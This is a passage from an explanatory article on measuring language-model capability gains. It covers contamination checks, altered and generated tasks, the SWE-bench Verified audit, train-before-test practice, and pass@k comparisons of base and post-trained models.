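Li and Flanigan looked for contamination in 12 models, the newest from early 2023, by comparing results on datasets older and newer than each model's training data. They used 16 classification datasets, which gave 192 model-dataset pairs. The dataset was older in 136 pairs and newer in 56. Models beat the strategy of always giving the most common answer significantly more often on the older datasets.

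Greater difficulty in the newer datasets probably doesn't explain the result. Li and Flanigan looked at the scores of models that other researchers had fine-tuned for each dataset in the conventional way, and found almost no relationship between these scores and the dataset's year of release (R² = 0.001). Evaluators who use recent tasks should make a similar check, because software projects and exams also change over time.

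Data collected before a test item was published can't contain copies of the published item, but it may contain an older source, since an examiner may have lightly edited a question from ten years ago. A developer's stated cutoff date may also cover only pretraining. And evaluators need new tests for every model, because the next one's training data may include this year's test.

### Altering known tasks

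Another method that takes little effort is to change the details of existing problems. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates in *GSM-Symbolic* by replacing the names and numbers with variables. They specified the possible values of each variable and the conditions each problem had to meet, such as having a whole-number answer. A program then produced 50 versions of every problem, 5,000 in all, and calculated the answers.

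Most of the 25 models Mirzadeh and colleagues tested did worse on the altered problems. Google's Gemma2-9B fell from 87% on the 100 originals to an average of 79.1%, though GPT-4o hardly changed, going from 95% to 94.9%. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. The researchers suggested contamination as one explanation for the drops and concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

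Later work gives good reasons to doubt this. The average over the 5,000 altered problems is fairly precise, but it is compared with a score from only 100 originals. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* argued that a proper test must account for uncertainty in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues disagree with the assumptions behind this analysis, but accept that if those assumptions hold, their results are not statistically significant.

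In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that lets each template have its own difficulty, and found a significant change in only 8. They also found that the altered problems contained larger numbers than the originals. They measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question, so that 44 and 58 together count for about 3.4. Correcting for number size removed the significance in half of the remaining cases. Mirzadeh and colleagues had anticipated the objection that larger numbers might explain the change, and had shown that two of the models were very accurate at arithmetic in this range, but small models can still lose a few points because of larger numbers.

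The largest drops in the original study came from adding a clause that looked relevant but wasn't supposed to affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. GPT-4o's score fell to 63.1% on problems like this.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tried to repeat this result with newer models. The original problems weren't public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the extra clauses and GPT-5.5 judged whether each was irrelevant. Only 117 of 945 passed. On the unfiltered problems, scores fell about as much as in 2024. On the 117 that passed, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from no loss. A sample this small could miss a loss of a few points, but not one of 30. The filter may have made the test too easy,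 since a model judge could reject exactly the clauses that confuse other models. But many of the rejected clauses were ambiguous. One gave last month's sale price as well as the usual price, and a sensible reader might wonder which to use.

Altering a task prevents a model from solving it by recalling an exact answer, but the model may still recall a method. If the alteration also makes the task harder or less clear, the evaluator can mistake a resulting drop in score for a lack of understanding. MGSM-Pro uses altered tasks to test mathematics in nine languages, with five versions of each problem. When the digits changed, scores fell sharply in many of the languages with little training data.

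### Generating tasks by program

A program can also create tasks from scratch. The evaluator writes the rules, a procedure for choosing random instances, a solver that finds the correct answers, and a difficulty setting. People should then try a sample of the tasks, since a small error in the program can spoil thousands of them.

For the invented operation above, the program could choose new multipliers each time and adjust the difficulty by changing the number of operations in a chain. It can produce enough questions that the evaluator never has to reuse one. But if both multipliers range from 1 to 6, there are only 36 rules. A developer who knew about the test could train a model on all of them, and later questions would look new but use rules the model had trained on. The number of distinct rules therefore matters more than the number of questions.

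Mirzadeh and colleagues show why adjustable difficulty is useful. They made harder versions of their templates by adding one or two relevant clauses. For example, to a problem about the price of a phone call, they added a second price reduction after 25 minutes, and then a discount for large bills.

| Model | Altered problems | One added clause | Two added clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% |
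| Phi-3.5-mini | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% |

GPT-4o leads Phi-3.5-mini by about 13 points on the easiest set and 43 points on the hardest. However, adding a clause doesn't always add exactly one step of reasoning, so a difficulty setting like this needs checking against how long people take on the tasks or how often they succeed.

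The same researchers fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 generated problems with one added clause, using templates that weren't in the test. The model improved slightly on problems with one added clause but got worse on problems with two. Practice on generated tasks may therefore help only at the difficulty practised, at least for a model this small. If a new model improves at one difficulty but not at the next, practice is a possible explanation.

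### Matched pairs

However carefully an evaluator builds unfamiliar tasks, one score on them doesn't show whether familiarity helped on the usual tests. A matched-pair design can. It uses a familiar set and an unfamiliar set that are equally hard for people, and both models attempt both. Suppose the old model scores 50% on the familiar tasks and 40% on the unfamiliar ones, and the new model scores 80% and 60%. The result is

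(80 − 50) − (60 − 40) = 10.

Ten of the 30 points gained on familiar tasks depended on familiarity.

This measures how much of a gain depends on familiarity, but it doesn't show which training stage produced the gain. The new model might be more familiar with these tasks because pretraining included more web pages about them, or because its developer added them to reinforcement learning. The 20-point gain on unfamiliar tasks could also come from either stage. To find out, the evaluator would have to give both sets of tasks to all four models in the grid.

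*GSM-Symbolic* provides a rough example in its scores for two versions of a small instruction-tuned model from the French company Mistral. Version 0.1 solved 42% of the original problems and 30.5% of the altered ones, and version 0.3 solved 56% and 50%. The gain was 14 points on the originals and 19.5 on the altered problems, so there is no sign that it depended on having seen the originals. But with 100 originals, the standard error of the 14-point gain alone is about 7 points if the two scores' errors are independent. A matched pair can also detect only familiarity that differs between its two sets, so this comparison would miss any benefit from practising school mathematics in general, which would help on both.

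The hardest part is making the two halves equally difficult. Zhang and colleagues checked GSM1k in several ways. They showed people five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and offered a reward for finding the odd one out. People succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, which is within chance variation of the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems. With only 14 people in the group, this comparison could easily have missed a 10% difference in difficulty.

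Problems that are equally hard for people aren't necessarily equally hard for models, which may struggle with long numbers that a person with a calculator would hardly notice. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K, and found little difference between the two sets. This is a good kind of check, but models that old presumably solved few problems in either set.

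### Checking for overlap

Before using a suite, an evaluator should search for its tasks in the training data. Text matching flags a task if it shares a long enough run of words with a training document. It finds direct copies but misses translations and paraphrases, and it can miss a copy in a different file format. Embedding similarity converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then flags tasks whose lists are similar to those of training documents. This finds more paraphrases, but the evaluator has to choose a similarity threshold. That is hard in school mathematics, where almost every problem resembles thousands of others and two problems with nearly the same wording can need different methods.

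Both searches require the training data. Developers of open models such as Olmo 3 publish theirs, but most frontier developers don't. An outsider can search public collections of web pages instead. Finding a task there suggests that a developer could have trained on it, but failing to find it is weak evidence that the model hasn't met it, because a secret corpus may also contain licensed books, users' conversations and generated practice problems.

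The remaining option is to look for traces in the model's behaviour, for example by asking it to continue a test item from memory. Li and Flanigan describe such methods as precise but likely to miss a lot. A model that recites an item has almost certainly seen it, but it may also have seen items it doesn't recite. A model can also appear to recite an answer it has never seen if the correct answer has only one natural wording, as a short database query often does.

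Zhang and colleagues checked for overlap statistically by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test set, assuming that training on a text makes it more predictable to the model. This measure had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the drop in score on GSM1k. One of the most overfitted models, Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, assigned the test text a relatively low probability. Its developers had used a reward model trained on individual solution steps, which may have inflated its score by conveying how to solve such problems without revealing the problems themselves. The Llemma mathematics models did about equally well on both sets even though their public training data contained a few GSM8K items, so overlap does not always inflate a score.

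### How SWE-bench Verified failed

SWE-bench Verified had several of these problems at once. OpenAI introduced this set of 500 GitHub issues in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidates to remove faulty ones. A model receives the code and a description of an issue, and has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. Developers soon widely used the scores to show progress in programming.

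In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One test, for example, required a function whose name the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for things the description hadn't requested, such as fixes for three bugs when the description covered only one. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

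OpenAI also tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for contamination. It gave GPT-5 the details of each problem and had it question each model for 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. All three models reproduced the original fix or details of the description for some problems, and Gemini did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number. Because GPT-5 knew the answers and might have revealed them, another model checked the strongest cases for hints. OpenAI published examples rather than a rate, so the audit shows that models from three companies were contaminated but not how much this raised their scores.

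Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse. If a test requires something that the task description doesn't mention, a model that has never seen the original fix will usually fail, while one that has memorized it may pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included the fact that the Django software project had introduced it around version 4.1.

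The 82 faulty problems are 16% of the benchmark, so if no model could solve them without such knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so further improvement would have depended more and more on memory. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels it "Flawed". OpenAI points to GDPval as an alternative, a collection of tasks that professionals write privately and trained reviewers grade. This costs more, but avoids both public solutions and rigid automatic tests.

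### Choosing tasks that the old model failed

OpenAI's figure of 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500 problems, because the audit covered only the ones o3 had trouble with, and faulty problems are more common among these. Choosing problems that a model failed is a sensible way to find faults but a serious mistake when measuring a gain. It is an easy mistake to make, because tasks that the old model failed seem like a natural test for the new one.

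Suppose the old model has a 30% chance of solving each of 1,000 tasks. It attempts each once and fails about 700, which the evaluator keeps as the new test. The old model's score on this test is zero because the test contains only tasks it failed. But its chance of solving each task is still 30%, so it will solve about 210 if it tries again. An evaluator who retested the same model as if it were a new one would therefore measure a gain of about 30 percentage points.

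Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes the effect smaller. If the average success rate is μ and the variance of the rates between tasks is V, the expected score on a second attempt at the failed tasks is

μ − V/(1 − μ).

Suppose the model never solves half of the tasks and solves the other half 60% of the time. The average is still 30%, and V is 0.09, so the second score is 0.30 − 0.09/0.70, or 17%. Requiring more failures helps in this case. After five failures on each task, almost all the remaining tasks are ones the model can't solve, and it scores 0.6% on another attempt. If the model has a 30% chance of solving each task, though, requiring five failures leaves fewer tasks but the expected score stays at 30%.

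Retesting the old model on the selected tasks gives it a fairer starting score but doesn't remove all of the bias. Suppose a new model has the same 30% average as the old one, but its strengths lie on an unrelated half of the tasks. On tasks selected because the old model failed them once, the old model scores 17% on its second attempt and the new model scores 30%. The apparent 13-point gain arises only because the selection favoured tasks in the old model's weak areas. An evaluator should select tasks by how hard people find them, or by another measure that uses neither model's results.

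### Floors, ceilings and leaks

A suite also has to be neither too hard nor too easy. If both models fail every task, the new one may still be better in ways the test can't detect. With no successes on 200 independent tasks, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 1.5%. Guessing can raise the lowest score we should expect. The invented operation has seven possible answers, so a model that guesses at random will be right about 14% of the time.

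Scores near the ceiling can distort comparisons between matched familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Suppose a new model improves from 90% to 97% on familiar tasks and from 50% to 70% on unfamiliar ones. The gain is larger on the unfamiliar tasks in percentage points (20 against 7) but larger on the familiar tasks in log-odds (1.28 against 0.85). Such reversals are less likely if both sets include a range of difficulties, so that most scores stay well away from 0% and 100%.

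Private tasks can also leak during testing, because an evaluator normally has to send them to the developer's computers to test a model that runs there. Li and Flanigan suspect that this happened with FOMC, a dataset about central bank statements. Its creators had tested GPT-3 models on it before publishing it, and later versions of GPT-3 did unusually well on it. Zhang and colleagues assumed that companies don't normally train on tasks sent for testing, but they held back a few finished problems in case GSM1k leaked. If a later model does much better on the used problems than on the reserve, a leak is likely. The reserve has to be fairly large for this comparison to work. With 100 problems and a success rate of 80%, the standard error of the reserve score is 4 points.

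A developer can gain an advantage from seeing scores even if the tasks stay secret. Suppose it tests ten equally good checkpoints on 200 tasks and releases the one with the highest score. If each score has an independent standard error of 3.5 points, the released checkpoint will score about 5 points above its true ability on average. An evaluator can limit this by restricting the number of tests and keeping a fresh set of tasks for the final model.

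## Giving every model the same practice before the test

Keeping a test suite secret doesn't make it equally unfamiliar to every model. A base model can have the knowledge to answer a question and still fail because it doesn't put the answer in the required format, such as MATH's typesetting command. Post-trained models have been trained on such formats, so anyone comparing raw scores would credit post-training with knowledge the base model already had. The 5% METR reported for the GPT-4 base model may include such failures.

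One remedy, which researchers call train-before-test, is to give every model the same short training on similar tasks before testing it. If the gap between two models then closes, a little training was enough to supply what the weaker one lacked.

### Older and newer base models

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, applied this remedy to 56 open base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, because around then developers began to report putting question-and-answer material into pretraining. The tests were GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. To compare models at equal compute, the researchers fitted

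A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, c is the point below which models only guess, α is the rate of improvement above it, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at the same compute. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same data before each test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems before GSM8K. The older models gained much more from this than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead shrank to almost nothing on both tests. The best accuracy available for a given amount of compute had seemed to improve a lot since November 2023, but after this fine-tuning the improvement was only a sixth as large.

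Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked the method by creating the problem on purpose. They fine-tuned copies of the older models on the practice data, which gave the copies a lead over the originals much like that of the newer models. The lead disappeared when they gave the originals and the copies the same further practice.

Another of their experiments shows how much newer models' lead can depend on question format alone. Evaluators usually score two other tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead under this method. When the researchers listed the answers with letters and asked for a letter, newer models led by roughly as much as on MMLU. Removing the letters from MMLU removed their lead there. Newer models had mainly become better at answering multiple-choice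 questions. Memorized test items can't easily explain the difference between formats, because the questions were the same in both.

A four-model grid would correctly attribute that improvement to pretraining. But an evaluator could easily mistake it for the effect of scale, or for broader knowledge.

The correction works only if, after enough practice, a model's head start no longer matters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the older models did catch up, which is some evidence that the condition holds. But the newer models kept a significant lead on the hardest problems in MATH and on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question. They may have been better, or the practice may have suited these tests poorly, since most of the practice questions had four options. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the lead fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and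 was no longer significant.

A lead that isn't statistically significant may still be real. In a separate analysis of GSM8K, the researchers estimated that the newer models had zero advantage beyond what practice explained, with a standard error of 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a real advantage of up to about 6 points.

### Whether benchmarks agree after practice

If practice removes accidental differences in preparation, different benchmarks should agree more about which models are best. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned every model for every benchmark, which produced 1,464 models. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Fine-tuning raised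 the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs on average, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

Showing the models five worked examples in the prompt, which doesn't require changing their weights, raised τ only to 0.61.

Much of the agreement reflects model size, because large models beat small ones on nearly everything. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, τ was 0.19 before practice and only 0.28 after it, so practice is unlikely to show which of two similarly sized releases is better. However, the ranking after practice seems to reflect pretraining at least partly. For base models, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt could predict that ranking fairly well (τ = 0.78) from how accurately each model predicted text written in 2025 before any practice.

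### Practice without a training set

Both studies needed thousands of practice examples. A suite of unfamiliar tasks normally has none, and if evaluators take examples from elsewhere, the result depends on which ones they choose. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. An evaluator could therefore make the base model look weak by choosing the least helpful dataset.

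Wang and Heckel's alternative needs hardly any labelled data because it uses reinforcement learning on a single problem whose answer the evaluator knows. For MATH500, they chose a problem at random from the easiest level and trained the model on it for 100 rounds, with 32 attempts per round. Training on one easy problem can teach the model to reason in steps and put its final answer where the marking program checks for it, without teaching it much mathematics.

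The model then practises on the test questions without their answers. It writes 32 responses to a question, and the most common final answer counts as correct. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the reward for each response with the rewards for the others:

aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/s.

Here rᵢ is 1 if response i agrees with the majority and 0 if it doesn't, r̄ is the average of the 32 rewards and s is their standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive aᵢ more likely and the others less likely. If 20 of the 32 responses agree, each of those has an aᵢ of about +0.77 and each of the other 12 has about −1.29. After 300 training steps of four questions each, the evaluator scores the model against the real answers.

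If the most common answer is wrong, training reinforces the mistake. The labelled problem reduces this risk by making the model's first votes more sensible. Wang and Heckel tested a small Qwen model without this step on a set of hospital cases with four possible diagnoses. After going straight to majority voting, the model diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, and its accuracy was 25%, the same as guessing. With both stages and one labelled case for each diagnosis, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9% to 42.3%.

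Models that practise on the test questions, even without the answers, might improve only on those questions. To check this, Wang and Heckel split MATH500 at random, let models practise on 250 problems and tested them on the other 250. A range of small models scored almost equally on the two halves, so they hadn't just settled on answers to particular questions. But the check can't show whether they had learned a format or some mathematics, because either would help on both halves.

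The method was also stable. Repeating it with three different labelled problems changed MATH500 accuracy by less than 1%. The 16% change for fine-tuning isn't quite comparable, because it came from replacing a whole dataset, a much larger change than replacing one easy problem with another. The method also took less time than fine-tuning, at least for a very small model on GSM8K. Practice and testing took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, while fine-tuning and testing took about 32 times as long.

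### The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B

Wang and Heckel used this method to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions of it that Alibaba and various research groups had post-trained for mathematical reasoning. According to published scores, the post-trained versions scored an average of 27.07 points higher than the base model. After every model had the same practice, the gap nearly vanished, and the base model scored higher than several of the post-trained ones.

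The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models kept an advantage. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning smaller models on reasoning written by its much stronger R1 model. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning were gains in familiarity with the task. They also conclude that learning from a stronger model can add something more lasting, as Li and Liu suggest too.

The 27.07-point change comes from tests in earlier papers, which Wang and Heckel didn't rerun under their own conditions, so some of it may come from different prompts or limits. A smaller experiment with Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 gives an idea of how much such differences could matter. The base model in that experiment had already had extra training on mathematics.

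| | Published score | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500, base model | 0.6% | 40.5% |
| MATH500, after reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 46.3% |
| OlympiadBench, base model | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| OlympiadBench, after reinforcement learning | 14.7% | 12.5% |

The gap on MATH500 shrank from 49.4 points to under 6. Nearly all of that came from the base model's improvement, but 3.7 points came from a drop in the post-trained model's score. Either the practice made it worse or the new test conditions were harder. The limit of 3,072 tokens per response may have caused the drop. If so, it may have lowered the DeepSeek models' scores more than most, because they tend to write long chains of reasoning, and their real advantage may be larger than Wang and Heckel measured.

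Even so, a model whose score rises from 0.6% to 40.5% with one labelled problem and no other answers was clearly better at mathematics than its first score suggested.

### Whether practice adds ability

The practice is itself post-training, so these results don't show that post-training did almost nothing. Wang and Heckel compared a base model that had some reinforcement learning with models that had the same reinforcement learning on top of whatever post-training their developers had already done. The small remaining gap shows that practice that takes little compute can largely replace the developers' post-training on these tests, though both may have added the same ability.

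Majority voting limits what the practice can add, since it gives the model no information about which answers are right. The practice mostly makes the model's most common answer more frequent. If a model solves a problem in 40% of attempts and its errors are scattered among many different answers, practice can push its success rate towards 100%. If its most common answer is wrong, practice will probably lower its success rate. Some learning could still carry over from problems it gets right to harder ones, so the gain may not come only from greater reliability.

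Reliability also matters, because a user who asks only once is much better served by a model that succeeds 95% of the time than by one that succeeds 40% of the time. Post-training deserves credit for that difference in the released model. This objection is still compatible with a narrower claim, that the base model could gain most of the 27 points with little help. Sampling the base model many times tests that claim more directly, because it doesn't change the weights.

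### Small models

Wang and Heckel's main comparison used models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the largest model in the ranking study had 14 billion. Frontier models are much larger, and their developers spend far more on post-training than the research groups behind the Qwen variants did.

Failures of format may matter less at larger scales. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that older models without practice began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 10²² floating-point operations (the individual calculations used in pretraining). After 64,000 practice examples, the threshold fell to about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly a seventeenth as much. Practice let small models show knowledge that larger models could already show without it. The correction may therefore be small for a frontier model answering ordinary exam questions. It could still be large for one using an unfamiliar interface,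 but experiments on 7-billion-parameter models can't establish how large. The reason for giving models practice still holds despite the small scale of these studies, but the 27 points can't be used as an estimate for frontier models.

### What Qwen had already seen

Qwen's base models may also have been pretrained on MATH500 problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 question and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the incomplete questions, many of which could not be solved from the part shown. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scored 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen's exact completions fell to zero. This pattern is hard to explain unless many of the MATH500 problems were in Qwen's training data.

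*Spurious Rewards* (2025) reports an even odder result from training the same model with reinforcement learning, using rewards that had little or nothing to do with whether its answers were right.

| Reward during training | Gain on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| Agreement with the majority | 27.1 points |
| Correct answers to a single problem | 26.0 points |
| Agreement with a wrong answer | 24.1 points |
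| Random | 21.4 points |

The rewards unrelated to correctness often failed to help Llama and OLMo models. The researchers traced part of Qwen's gain to its habit of working through problems by writing code, without running it. Qwen did this in 65% of responses before training and in more than 90% afterwards. A random reward can't teach mathematics, so the 21.4-point gain must have come from habits or memories the model already had.

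This matters for Wang and Heckel's method because its two stages use a single problem and majority agreement. On this model, almost any reinforcement learning would have closed most of the gap. That supports their claim that post-training didn't create the 27 points, whether the base model was drawing on skill or on memory. But it weakens the claim that the base model could reason as well as its post-trained versions, since the base model may partly have been recalling answers. The split-half check can't rule this out, because contamination would affect both halves.

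Two other results from Wang and Heckel are less exposed to the problem. Their Llama comparison shows a similar narrowing, and the Llama models show much less sign of memorization. They also tested the Qwen models on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition held after Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math, and the average gap across their four benchmarks was small. But AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so it is weak evidence by itself.

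Another experiment in *Reasoning or Memorization?* is probably the most relevant to unfamiliar tasks. The researchers used a program to generate new arithmetic problems that Qwen couldn't have seen, then repeated the reinforcement learning. On these problems, Qwen improved steadily with correct rewards but not with random or wrong ones. This need for accurate feedback makes it risky to assume that a gap on an unfamiliar suite would close as easily as the one on MATH500.

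### Practising for an unfamiliar test

Practice also makes the tasks less unfamiliar, since a model can learn a lot about a new kind of puzzle over hundreds of training steps. Here are invented scores for two releases on such a suite.

| | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Old release | 10% | 45% |
| New release | 40% | 55% |

The new release leads by 30 points before practice and by 10 after it. If the suite is meant to test how well a model handles unfamiliar tasks, the other 20 points may reflect a real improvement in that ability, not just familiarity with the tasks. The 10-point lead is more useful for predicting how the two models would compare after a customer, or someone who had stolen the weights, fine-tuned both for the task.

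An evaluator can reduce this problem by having models practise the format separately from the skill. For the invented operation ∘ from the previous section, models could practise ordinary arithmetic with the same layout and place for the answer, and never see the symbol. For a suite of games, they could practise sending valid moves in a trivial game with no hidden rules. A base model that still fails after this practice probably has trouble with the task itself.

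Majority voting won't work for every suite. Wang and Heckel note that it doesn't suit code, where two correct programs can look quite different, and they haven't tried it on multi-step tasks. In a game like those in ARC-AGI-3, a model makes a long series of moves, so there is no single final answer to vote on. The evaluator would have to write practice games with their own scoring and decide how closely they should resemble the test. The report should describe the practice and give every model's score before and after it, because only the earlier score shows how the model did while the tasks were still unfamiliar.

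## Sampling the base model many times

An evaluator can avoid the side effects of practice by sampling the unchanged base model many times on each task. If the base model occasionally succeeds, post-training may only have made a rare success reliable. If only the post-trained model succeeds, post-training may have added an ability the base model lacked.

The same test can reveal a gain from pretraining that doesn't show up in ordinary scores. Suppose the old base model solves a task in 0.01% of attempts and the new one in 1%. With one attempt each, both will almost certainly fail. With 128 attempts each, the old model has about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, and the new one has about a 72% chance. Better pretraining has raised the success rate a hundredfold, although users may only notice after post-training has made success common.

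### Estimating pass@k

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 0.5% chance per attempt has a 47% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts.

Evaluators don't know p. They could make k attempts and see whether any succeed, but the result would depend heavily on luck. It is better to make a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

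pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of possible sets of k attempts that contain no success. For example, if one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 50%. Putting c/n into the simpler formula as an estimate of p would give 44%, and this shortcut is too low on average. The evaluator then averages pass@k over all the tasks.

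A model that fails 128 times in a row may still be able to do the task. Its true success rate could be as high as 2.3%, because a model with that rate would fail all 128 attempts about 5% of the time. An evaluator would need about 3,000 failures in a row on that task to rule out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence.

### Where the base model catches up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning lets models solve problems that their base models can't. They mainly compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with versions that other researchers had trained on mathematics problems. The models attempted each problem in six mathematics benchmarks up to 128 or 1,024 times, with the same prompts and no worked examples.

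The trained models did better with one attempt. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it at intervals on 821 competition problems that they had kept out of training.

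| | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the score for a single attempt but slightly reduced the number of problems the model could solve at all. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once, while a trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes models find correct answers more efficiently but doesn't extend their reasoning beyond the base model's. In contrast, they found that a Qwen model fine-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, stayed ahead of its base model at every k. This is consistent with Wang and Heckel's experiments, in which such models also kept their advantage.

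Results on the 29 school mathematics problems from *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* support the same conclusion. The base model got all of them wrong when it gave its single most likely answer, but 23.5% of its randomly sampled answers were correct. Its pass@k was 78% at k = 8, 97% at k = 32 and 100% at k = 64. In another experiment, the researchers took a similar small model and strengthened the same internal features that reinforcement learning had strengthened. Most of these features concerned layout, such as breaks between steps and markers around the answer. Without any training, this raised accuracy under strict marking from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the 17.5% the model reached after a short training run.

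The study's longer training run, which raised accuracy even under lenient marking, probably did improve the model's reasoning. But that run used a different model from the one tested on the 29 problems, so results on those problems can't show whether sampling the base model many times would also have matched the later gains.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen mathematics model on a single problem that was already fairly easy for it. Its MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems. The model can hardly have learned that much mathematics from one easy problem. Part of the gain came from better formatting, and some may have come from memory, since a related Qwen model could recite much of MATH500.

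### How certain the crossings are

Some of these crossings are too small to be sure of. Estimates of pass@100 and pass@101 use almost the same data, so separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) instead estimated the uncertainty in the difference between the curves across all k at once, keeping each problem's results for every k together. Yang accepted a crossing only if the trained model was clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one.

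Yang retested four of the trained models from Yue and colleagues' study on 1,000 problems. All four models' curves visibly crossed those of their base models, but only one crossing met this standard, and it no longer did after a correction for testing many models. The other three trained models may still have fallen behind their base models, because a test with 1,000 problems can easily miss a small loss. The problems also differed from those in the original study. Yang found that adding problems increases the chance of detecting a loss much more than adding attempts at each problem.

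The limit on answer length can also create or hide a crossing. DeepScaleR is a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, its base model hit the limit in 30.6% of attempts and DeepScaleR in 12.2%, and the base model never overtook DeepScaleR within 64 attempts. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, these shares fell to 5.6% and 0.4%, and the base model overtook DeepScaleR by a margin that met Yang's standard.

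On 1,060 further competition problems with the longer limit, Yang confirmed crossings for two 1.5-billion-parameter models but found no clear loss for two 7-billion-parameter models. The losses came from the 2% to 3% of problems on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. For example, one base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Of the problems that the base models had solved only once in 128 or 256 attempts, the trained models solved most more often, typically by a factor of two to seven.

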